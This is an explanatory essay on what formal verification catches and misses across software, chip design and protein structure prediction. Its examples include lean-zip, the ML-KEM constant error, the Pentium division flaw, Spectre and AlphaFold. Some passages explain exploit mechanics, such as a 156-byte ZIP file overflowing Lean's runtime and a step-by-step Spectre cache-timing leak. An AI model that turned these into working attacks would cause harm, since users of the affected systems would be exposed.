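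Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified prototypes' protocols and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in practical use. All four had protocol bugs, but these made up only 12 of the 555 bugs sampled, about 2%, while 390 were in data storage and management tools. Even perfect proofs of the protocols would have prevented few of the reported bugs. The unverified systems have many more features and users than the prototypes, so their bug totals are not directly comparable.

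### A small file that claims to be enormous

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and its proofs. It is a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method itself.

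kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent then ran the program 105,823,818 times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

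The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A ZIP file states how much data it contains. An attacker can make a file of only 156 bytes that claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits into 64 bits. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, but the processor keeps only the last 64 bits of the sum:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

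The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The excess overwrites other memory, which attackers can often exploit. When the post appeared, every version of Lean had this fault and a fix was pending.

The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. When a file's stated size was several exabytes, the reader requested that much memory without checking the size, and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the real one. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so the crash did not contradict any theorem.

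The test doesn't show how much of the clean result is due to the proofs. Lean prevents most memory faults by design, even in programs without theorems. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only files that lean-zip made, but an attacker would send files that lean-zip would never make.

### A wrong number in the definition

A fault in the specification itself became known in February 2026. ML-KEM, an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Signal, a messaging app with about 40 million daily users, relies on a version of ML-KEM from Cryspen's libcrux library.

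ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens some of them to d bits to save space. The receiving computer has to turn a shortened number y back into an approximation of the original. The standard defines the result as

3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

A program that always rounds down can get the same result by first adding half the divisor. With d = 4, the divisor is 16 and half of it is 8. For y = 1, the calculation is

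(3329 + 8) / 16 = 208.56…, which rounds down to 208.

The formal definition in libcrux added 1,664 instead:

(3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312.06…, which rounds down to 312.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reported the error, traces it to the number 1,664 (half of 3,329, rounded down). That number belongs in the opposite calculation, which shortens a number and divides by 3,329, but someone had used it in both.

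The definition gives a wrong result for every input at four of the five lengths ML-KEM uses (1, 4, 5 and 10 bits). At 11 bits, it gives the right result for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, contrary to Symbolic Software's claim that it is wrong for every input at all five lengths. Those 1,408 inputs include 0 and 1, so testing only those two numbers at that length would not have revealed the mistake.

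The program used the correct formula, so nobody's messages were affected. A proof was supposed to show that the program matched the definition, but Cryspen's default settings accepted the proof without checking it. The program returns 208 where the definition requires 312, so the proof could not have succeeded, and trying to check it would have exposed the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even a complete proof would only have shown that the program matched a wrong definition.

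The same report describes two more errors that survived because the proofs did not run. One was a missing step in the definition of encryption, and the other was a supporting theorem that numbers as large as 4,095 always fit in a single bit.

Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had written the faulty definition and had just defended the company's methods in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and invited people to report any they found. His post does not discuss the wrong constant, because Symbolic Software reported it afterwards, in reply. The post does stress that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux was still in pre-release, and that most bugs turn up in unverified code. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan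 as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", but he was talking about the company's warnings to users about other flaws.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, counts 13 vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. The two companies were already in open conflict, and Symbolic Software says that Cryspen had blocked its account, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and later work supports parts of both positions. *Roughly one in twelve* describes about 181 million comparisons of Cryspen's libcrux and four other ML-KEM libraries, in which libcrux never disagreed with the rest. Such comparisons cannot reveal a mistake that all five libraries share.

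The wrong constant was easy to recognize because the standard contains the right formula, but many aims have no such standard. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses programs that pad text on the left to a given width. Several people have proved such programs correct, but their theorems are about the number of characters, which is only a proxy for the width on the screen. A Hebrew letter with vowel marks counts as several characters, so the programs add too little padding. In some fonts, five letters M are also wider than five vertical bars, and nobody has a formal definition of "looks aligned".

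### What companies gain

Companies keep investing in verification despite these faults, partly because it narrows what reviewers need to check. Bhargavan describes HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the supporting code. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on a small part of the library, although they still have to trust the compilers and the proof checker.

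Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, describes how Amazon Web Services proves critical code correct, including key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon's service for managing encryption keys uses a verified ML-KEM library called mlkem-native. According to *Roughly one in twelve*, the library's proofs rule out memory faults in the C code and show that the hand-written assembly code computes the right results and that its running time does not reveal secrets. Earlier releases still had faults, including a read of four bytes too many.

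Kobeissi compared Amazon's verified cryptographic library with Cryspen's and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed considerably in how well they documented what they had proved and in whether they checked the proofs automatically after each change.

Proofs can also help developers make programs faster. Programmers often avoid hand-written assembly code because it is hard to review. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library written entirely by AI models, consists of assembly code for six processor families. If a proof shows that a heavily optimized routine still computes the right result, its developers can use it without understanding every optimization.

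Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). These theorems cover security properties, so a library could satisfy them and still compute a wrong result.

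In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further with Signal's software. They used AI agents to prove, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs are about the machine code that the processor runs, so they don't have to assume that the compiler worked correctly. They are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are about three times the length of seL4's C code.

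Leaving the compiler out of the trusted base is valuable because people keep finding faults in the software that verified programs rely on. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory faults in the standard libraries of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent them. Some affect code that follows all of Rust's safety rules. A proof about Rust source code usually assumes these libraries are correct, but a proof about the compiled program can cover them.

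### Which step the faults belong to

The faults can be sorted by the five steps at which value gets lost between a problem and a result.

| Step | Faults |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nobody had tried to prove the faulty parts of CompCert's front end or lean-zip's archive reader |
| Stating the aim | 2 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found; the wrong constant in libcrux; the width of padded text |
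| Modelling the world | 11 of the 16 bugs; CompCert's 16-bit number; the overflow in Lean's runtime |
| Trusting the checker | 3 of the 16 bugs; the proofs in libcrux that never ran |
| Using the answer | Cryspen's documentation listed modules as verified although the default settings skipped their proofs |

Modelling accounts for the largest group of failures, but the counts partly reflect where researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core of the provers. The studies also mostly compared programs with an agreed standard or purpose, so they would not have detected the unsafe requirements that Leveson blames for most software accidents.

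Modelling errors are easier to fix in software verification than in biology, because a verified program interacts largely with other programs. Developers can specify those too and extend the proof to cover them. IronFleet left less code unverified than Verdi or Chapar, and had none of the 11 bugs found in the connecting code.

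## How many chip failures lie within what can be specified?

Proofs about software usually assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Engineers can prove much of that too, because a digital chip is a formal object before it is manufactured. Its design is a text that determines whether each signal is 0 or 1 at each clock tick.

Chipmakers have a strong reason to find mistakes at that stage. A company can fix a faulty program with an update, but it may have to remanufacture a faulty chip. For chips made with 3-nanometre technology, one set of masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* by Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and checking chips.

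### An exact standard for division

Arithmetic units suit formal questions especially well. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Under the IEEE 754 standard of 1985, the normal result of a division is the floating-point number closest to the true quotient, with a rule for ties. If numbers had three decimal digits, the result of 2/3 would have to be 0.667.

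A checker can confirm this without dividing. For positive numbers, q is a closest number to a/b if

|q × b − a| ≤ b × u/2

where u is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, here 0.001. For q = 0.667, the left side is 0.001 and the limit is 0.0015, so the answer passes. For q = 0.666, the left side is 0.002, so it fails.

Checking every possible division this way is impractical. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Checking a billion per second would take about 10²² years, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

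### The Pentium error

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers when he noticed that his results were slightly off. He traced the problem to the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor. In the best-known example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382…, but the Pentium gave 1.33373….

The Pentium worked out quotients in base 4. It chose each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 by looking up the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder in a table. A choice can be slightly too high or too low, because later digits correct it. But five cells in the table held 0 instead of 2. A 2 belongs where at least 4/3 of a unit in the current place is still missing from the quotient, and all the later digits together can add at most

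2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of a unit. After a wrong 0, the quotient could never catch up.

Intel estimated that the flawed Pentium would give a wrong result for one random division in nine billion. A finished chip could do that many divisions in a few hours, but engineers want to find errors before the chip is made, and simulating a design is far slower. At 1,000 simulated divisions a second, they would wait 104 days on average for the first error.

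Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry it offered to replace them all, and in January 1995 it put the cost at $475 million. The standard for a correct answer was almost ten years old by then. A complete proof would have exposed the missing entries without anyone having to guess which numbers to try.

### Proving arithmetic units correct

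A proof can follow the division one digit at a time. After each step, the dividend should equal the divisor times the quotient so far, plus the remainder, and the remainder should be small enough for the later digits to account for. If both conditions hold at the start and every step preserves them, they hold at the end for every pair of inputs. On the Pentium, the second condition fails at the five faulty cells.

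AMD, Intel's main competitor, commissioned a machine-checked proof of the division program for its K5 processor in 1995. Intel built up its own verification teams. In 2001 Bob Bentley, who worked on checking the Pentium 4, reported that formal verification had found over 100 of the nearly 8,000 bugs that Intel caught before manufacturing the chip. He thought that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check at that stage. One of the 20 affected multiplication, and random inputs would have triggered it about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts, or once in 16,000 years at a billion attempts a second.

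Intel later replaced some of its testing with proofs. Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that engineers had verified the Core i7's whole execution cluster, which carries out the processor's elementary operations. The engineers dropped the usual tests of that part, which aim to exercise as many situations as possible. The work took about 20 person-years, roughly as much as the proof of the seL4 operating-system core. They used symbolic simulation, which sends variables through the circuit instead of particular numbers, so one run covers every value the variables could have.

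By 2023, engineers could prove a 64-bit floating-point divider correct for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs. After they split the problem into smaller ones, the proof took seven and a half hours of computing.

### Comparing circuits and checking rules

Most of a chip doesn't do arithmetic, and engineers check those parts with two more general methods. Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit always behave alike. Designers write a readable version, and software turns it into logic gates and rearranges them to save space or power. The checker pairs up the inputs and storage cells of the two versions, which breaks the comparison into many small formulas. For each pair of formulas, it uses a SAT solver to look for an input that makes them differ.

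Suppose the original contains "x and (y or z)". If the new version has "(x and y) or (x and z)", the solver finds no difference, which amounts to a proof that the two are equivalent. If the new version has "(x and y) or z", the solver returns a counterexample, x = 0 and z = 1. However, a new version that is equivalent to the original will pass even if the original is wrong.

Property checking tests whether a design obeys a stated rule. *From Language to Logic* (2026) gives the example of a rule that certain storage cells must clear when the chip resets, some immediately and others at the next clock tick. The checker starts from the permitted initial states, works out which states the circuit can reach, and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns the inputs that lead to that state.

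Every extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. Checkers use formulas to handle many states at once, but large designs can still have too many to check. According to Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, a survey of chip projects in 2016, general property checking does not scale well to whole systems.

Engineers therefore often check only a limited number of clock ticks, which can miss many bugs that appear later. For example, an 8-bit counter that starts at 0 first overflows after 256 ticks, so a check of the first 20 ticks can't find a bug that the overflow causes.

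In *REFORGE* (2026), a study of AI-assisted repairs to faulty chip designs, 430 repairs passed a replay of functional tests. Of these, 140 had a proof that held for any number of steps, and the other 290 had one for at most 20 steps. Only 109 also met design limits such as area and power. A team that relied on the tests alone would have counted almost four times as many successes. All 140 unlimited proofs came from five of the 44 benchmark designs, so the proportions may not carry over to other chips.

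### Why few chips work the first time

The industry's main survey suggests that chips fail more often than they used to, even though proofs can cover every input. Siemens EDA runs the survey with the Wilson Research Group and asks engineers about "first-silicon success", meaning that the first version to come back from the factory is good enough to go into production. If it isn't, the company has to revise the design and manufacture it again, which engineers call a respin.

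| Year | First-silicon success | People in the whole survey | Main source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 1,492 | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 980 | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | 597 | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 | Sample provider |

The 2026 figure comes from Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens EDA's summary of the findings, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that 320 of the 604 participants worked on chips with fixed circuits. The success rate applies to this group, so 5% is about 16 people. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

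The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the drop from 24% to 14% could be due to a change in who answered the survey. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022, including members of the company's own training site. In 2024 it switched to a commercial provider of survey participants, which seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may see more kinds of failure. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) states that the 2024 participants still came from industry lists. The drop from 14% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the recruitment method did not change between those two surveys.

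A respin is also not always a serious setback. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Companies that build a chip for their own products may not count a fault as a bug if they can work around it in software.

Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* opens with the falling success rate, then promotes the company's own tools. To limit bias in the earlier surveys, the company left out its customer list and paid Wilson Research to run them. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that, in the 2024 survey, projects that used formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins. The proofs may have helped, but experienced teams may also be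 more likely both to use such methods and to avoid mistakes. Siemens EDA warns that the 2026 study doesn't establish what caused the decline.

### What the respins were for

Faults in a chip's logic are the most common reason for a respin. In the 2022 survey, the next four were analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* reported that 41% of respins involved the tuning of analog circuits, 11% safety features and 10% security features. Respondents could name several causes, so the shares for all causes add up to more than 100%. The 2026 results also mention firmware, the basic software built into a device.

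Longer lists of requirements could lower the success rate even if engineers were no worse at meeting each one. Suppose a chip has ten independent requirements and the team has a 90% chance of meeting each one. The chance of meeting them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 requirements, it falls to about 12%.

Many requirements beyond a chip's logic can be written down. *Towards Multidimensional Verification* (2019) describes two faults in a small on-chip network. One made the network malfunction while its power use stayed within the limit, and the other doubled the power use. A specification can include a power limit, but testing against it requires a model of the physical chip and an assumption about how busy the chip will be.

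The best available figures on faulty specifications are old. *An Efficient Runtime Validation Framework based on the Theory of Refinement* (2017) cites an earlier edition of the survey, in which about half of the flaws that led to respins were in the logic. Over 40% of these logic flaws came from incomplete or incorrect specifications, and over 40% came from changes to the specification. The two groups may overlap, since respondents could choose both.

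As a rough estimate, if over 40% of the logic flaws involved a faulty specification, under 60% did not, and those make up under 30% of all the flaws behind respins. A proof against the specification as written could have caught at most those logic flaws, plus some power and clocking faults, which people can also specify. Changes to the specification are a separate problem. The new version is just as formal as the old one, but engineers have to repeat the proofs in time.

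The trade press gives higher figures. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, Arturo Salz of Synopsys attributes "60-plus percent" of respins to specification issues, but he includes cases where engineers misread a correct specification. Schirrmeister attributes 70% to "design errors due to changes in the spec", which seems to merge two answers that the survey lists separately. Design errors, which proofs are good at catching, were the most common root cause of logic flaws in every edition of the survey from 2016 to 2022, most recently in Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2023).

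Physicists who build chips for particle detectors have also published error counts, and they have no commercial interest in the results. *Challenges in the verification of MOSAIX ASIC for ALICE ITS3* (2026), which covers a chip for the ALICE experiment at CERN, classifies 23% of the recorded errors as extra verification work caused by ambiguous documents or missing specifications. The team had to rebuild parts of its test system once it understood how the chip should behave during a reset. Two chips for another CERN experiment, CMS, had 216 and 44 functional bugs. *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (2024) attributes the lower number partly to a more mature specification, since a prototype of that chip already existed. The team had also fixed bugs in the parts that both chips shared.

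Other failures come from interactions that nobody specified. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when hardware, software and power management interact, even if every block of the chip is correct and every formal property holds. Sometimes engineers don't state the requirement until they switch on the finished chip.

### A leak that the instruction set allowed

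In January 2018 Jann Horn, Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that worked on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The chips complied with their instruction sets, which specified what each instruction does to memory and registers but generally not how long it takes.

Spectre exploits the way processors guess the result of a test in a program and carry on instead of waiting for it. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, and the program continues as if the guess had never been made. But the discarded work can leave data in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

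Suppose a program checks that a requested position is within a list, reads the value there, and uses the value to pick one of 256 pages in a table. An attacker requests valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then requests a position outside the list, where a secret value is stored. Acting on the wrong prediction, the processor reads the secret, say 83, and loads page 83. It soon discards the result, but page 83 stays in the cache, so when the attacker times a read from each of the 256 pages, page 83 is the fastest.

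A proof that these processors met their instruction sets would not have prevented the attack, because the specification didn't require secrets to stay secret, even though people wanted that. The danger was foreseeable, since Kocher had shown in 1996 that the running time of cryptographic programs can reveal their keys.

### Putting timing into the specification

In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed contracts that state what a processor may reveal. Let C(p, s) be everything the contract allows an attacker to learn when program p starts in state s, and let H(p, s) be what the attacker can observe on the chip, such as timing and the contents of the cache. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and any two starting states s and t,

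C(p, s) = C(p, t) implies H(p, s) = H(p, t).

In the Spectre example, let the secret be 83 in state s and 84 in state t. Suppose the contract allows an attacker to learn only which memory addresses the program uses when the processor executes it correctly. These addresses are the same in both states, because correct execution never reads the secret. But the chip loads page 83 in state s and page 84 in state t, so the attacker sees a difference and the chip violates the contract.

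An ordinary property checker looks at one run of a circuit at a time, but this rule compares two. Engineers can combine two copies of the circuit and check them as one, but that doubles the storage and squares the number of possible states. In 2023 Zilong Wang and colleagues proved that several small open-source processors satisfy contracts of this kind. Those processors are much simpler than the ones in phones and laptops.

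Some official instruction sets also specify timing. An optional part of RISC-V, an open instruction set, lists instructions whose running time must not depend on the data they handle. Arm and Intel offer similar guarantees for certain instructions. These rules protect cryptographic programs that use only the listed instructions, but they don't stop a processor from reading a secret after a wrong guess.

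A contract also covers only the observations included in H. In 2022 researchers described Hertzbleed, an attack on Intel and AMD processors that adjust their clock speed to the power they are using. Power use depends slightly on the data, so a calculation that always takes the same number of clock ticks can take more seconds for some data than for other data. The researchers recovered a cryptographic key from a server by timing its replies, even though its program always took the same number of ticks.

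## Why protein structure could be posed as a formal question, and what that was worth

Engineers can write an exact specification for a chip because they decide what the chip should do. Nobody designed the proteins in living cells, so the correct answer about a protein's shape has to come from measurement. Biologists still turned predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence into a question whose answers a program can score.

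Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence only makes sense if the sequence determines the shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen supplied the main evidence for this around 1960 with ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts up RNA. Four chemical bonds help hold the enzyme in shape by joining eight of its amino acids in pairs, and there are 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways to pair them. Anfinsen used chemicals to break the bonds and unfold the chain. When he removed the chemicals, the enzyme folded up again and recovered nearly all its activity, so the right pairing out of the 105 had formed without help from a cell. He concluded that a protein's sequence determines its shape under the conditions in which the protein normally works.

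In principle, the question of which arrangement of a protein's atoms is the most stable can be answered without any measurement. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes two obstacles to answering it. First, there are far too many shapes to try. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Second, no formula for stability is accurate enough to distinguish the right shape from wrong ones that score almost as well. Physics therefore didn't provide a usable way to check answers, so laboratories had to do it.

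Determining one protein structure costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and infer the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. Since the 1970s they have collected their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which now covers about 130,000 different proteins.

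### A contest with a numerical score

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. According to CASP (2026), the organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, and give contestants only the sequences. Once the laboratories have measured the structures, independent assessors compare the predictions with them. Because the structures are new, a program that had only memorized known ones would do badly.

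The best-known score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid. It works out what percentage of these atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. If the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 98, the score is their average, 87. Another prediction might place 88% of the atoms within 1 Å and the other 12% more than 8 Å away. All four percentages would be 88, giving it the higher score. But if the misplaced 12% form the pocket where a drug binds, the first prediction would be more useful to a chemist. The score is a proxy for usefulness, and it leaves out most of each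 amino acid's atoms.

CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's average as 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 96 targets, with a typical error of about 1.5 Å along the protein's backbone. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of AlphaFold 2's models were essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

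The clear score was part of the attraction for DeepMind. In Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP's co-founder John Moult says the company chose a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. He was commenting in August 2026 on news that DeepMind had dissolved the team. In 2020 he had called the problem "largely solved", but he says many related problems remain.

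### What AlphaFold learned from

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, explains that simulating the physics had proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins. Researchers had more success with evolutionary evidence. Suppose the 10th and 90th amino acids of a protein touch. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of related species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a program that detects this can infer that they are close in space. According to *Starting at Go*, all the leading prediction methods came to use both this idea and machine learning.

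AlphaFold 2 learned to combine such patterns with structures from the archive. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures would cost about $13 billion to determine, and the genome data added to that cost. The question can be stated in one line, but AlphaFold 2 needed decades of measurements to answer it. An AI sealed off from the world, like the one in Arbital's dialogue, would have needed another method.

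Checking a predicted structure still takes an experiment, because the confidence score AlphaFold gives each amino acid is its own estimate of its accuracy. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are. The team estimated, according to Hill and Stein's summary, that about 10% of the "very confidently" placed amino acids were meaningfully misplaced.

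### What the question leaves out

CASP's original question was posed as if each sequence had one correct structure. But the human protein lymphotactin switches between two very different folds, so a prediction of one fold would get a low score if the laboratory had measured the other. Many proteins also change shape when they bind to something, as haemoglobin does when it picks up oxygen. Cells attach phosphate groups or sugars to many proteins after making them, which can switch an enzyme on or off, and AlphaFold 2's input can't include these additions. Acidity, salt and the surrounding membrane can also affect a protein's shape. An experimenter can choose these conditions and measure the resulting shape, while AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a default shape.

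People can add some of this to the question by including a partner's sequence or a drug's chemical formula in the input, or by asking for several structures instead of one. CASP scores predictions of complexes (proteins bound to other molecules) against measured structures, much as it scores predictions of single proteins. Mohnen and Gans's claim that motion and complexes have "no clean computational statement" is therefore too strong for complexes.

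CASP now also asks for ensembles, the sets of shapes that a protein moves between. For some of these targets only indirect measurements exist, so the assessors calculate the measurements each submitted ensemble would produce and compare them with the real ones. Different ensembles can fit the data equally well. If a measurement gives an average distance of 30 Å between two parts of a protein, they may always be 30 Å apart, or they may spend half the time at 20 Å and half at 40 Å.

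### Using predicted structures to find drugs

Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Chemists use "docking" programs to calculate how a molecule might fit, either to learn how a known drug sits in the protein's pocket or to rank millions of molecules and test the most promising ones. AlphaFold 2's structures have worked much better for ranking molecules than for predicting how a known drug fits.

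In *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023) found that the predicted pockets were almost as accurate as experimental ones, but docking programs placed drugs in them much less accurately than in experimental structures. The review *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* reports that, on a large set of known complexes, docking succeeded about 20% of the time with AlphaFold 2's models and about 40% with crystal structures. A side chain, the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the backbone, can block the drug even if it is only slightly out of place. The models also usually show the pocket as it is when empty.

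The ranking results were more encouraging. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues reported that searches for new molecules had similar success rates with predicted and experimental structures of two receptors. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* describes a search for molecules that activate TAAR1, a possible target for psychiatric drugs. *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists* compares that search with one that used an experimental structure and essentially the same docking program. With the predicted structure, 60% of the tested molecules were active, a substantially higher rate than with the experimental structure. The molecules from the two searches bound about equally strongly.

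These results are compatible, because a search succeeds if enough of the top-ranked molecules bind, even if the program has placed them wrongly. The predicted TAAR1 structure showed the receptor in its inactive form, yet all the new molecules activated it. The researchers also used known active molecules to choose among 100 models of the receptor, keeping those that best separated the active molecules from decoys. A protein that nobody has studied may have no known active molecules to use for this selection.

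### Unfamiliar complexes

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Its results are hard to interpret when the training data contained similar complexes. For example, *Ultra-large virtual screening unveils potent agonists of the neuromodulatory orphan receptor GPR139* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed a molecule in the receptor GPR139 with an error of 2.7 Å, but its training data included structures of that receptor.

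*Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* describes a fairer test, with the drug seladelpar and two related proteins, PPARα and PPARγ. Laboratories deposited both structures after the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data. For PPARα, all five of the program's predictions were off by 2.3 to 2.6 Å, which is close, but researchers often require an error below 2 Å. For PPARγ, four of the five were off by about 8 Å. The fifth was off by only 3.5 Å but had the lowest confidence score, so relying on the scores would have meant discarding the best prediction. One drug and two proteins are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

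In CASP's 2024 round, contestants missed none of the folds of single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* therefore calls that problem "nearly solved". But CASP's call for new targets reports signs that progress has levelled off on other problems. Predictions of how drugs bind often fell short of experimental accuracy. For RNA and DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both failed badly without a similar known structure to work from.

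Antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognize viruses, were a major area of failure for AlphaFold 2. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* attributes its lower accuracy on them to missing evolutionary signals. The body can develop a new antibody within weeks of an infection, so the antibody and its target have no long history of changing together. AlphaFold 3 relies less on evolutionary signals.

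In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind launched, published results for a system that improves substantially on AlphaFold 3 for both drugs and antibodies, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The system is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily test it on complexes they choose. In August, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures with bound molecules for testing such programs, according to *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026).

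In the 2026 contest, CASP17, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including immune complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports the rankings, but a ranking doesn't show how close the winner's predictions came to the measured structures. CASP17's scores will also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because the organizers looked for proteins that AlphaFold 3 struggles with.

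### What happened to laboratory work

If predictions could replace experiments, laboratories should have started doing fewer experiments after DeepMind released its first predictions in July 2021. Hill and Stein found no such decline in the Protein Data Bank up to early 2024. By the end of that period, over 60% of new structures came from data that researchers had collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

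AlphaFold changed how researchers did the experiments. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, and researchers need both to reconstruct the structure. A common remedy, called molecular replacement, is to start from a similar structure and adjust it until it fits the data. This used to require a similar protein whose structure somebody had already solved. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold predictions worked after every starting model from the archive had failed.

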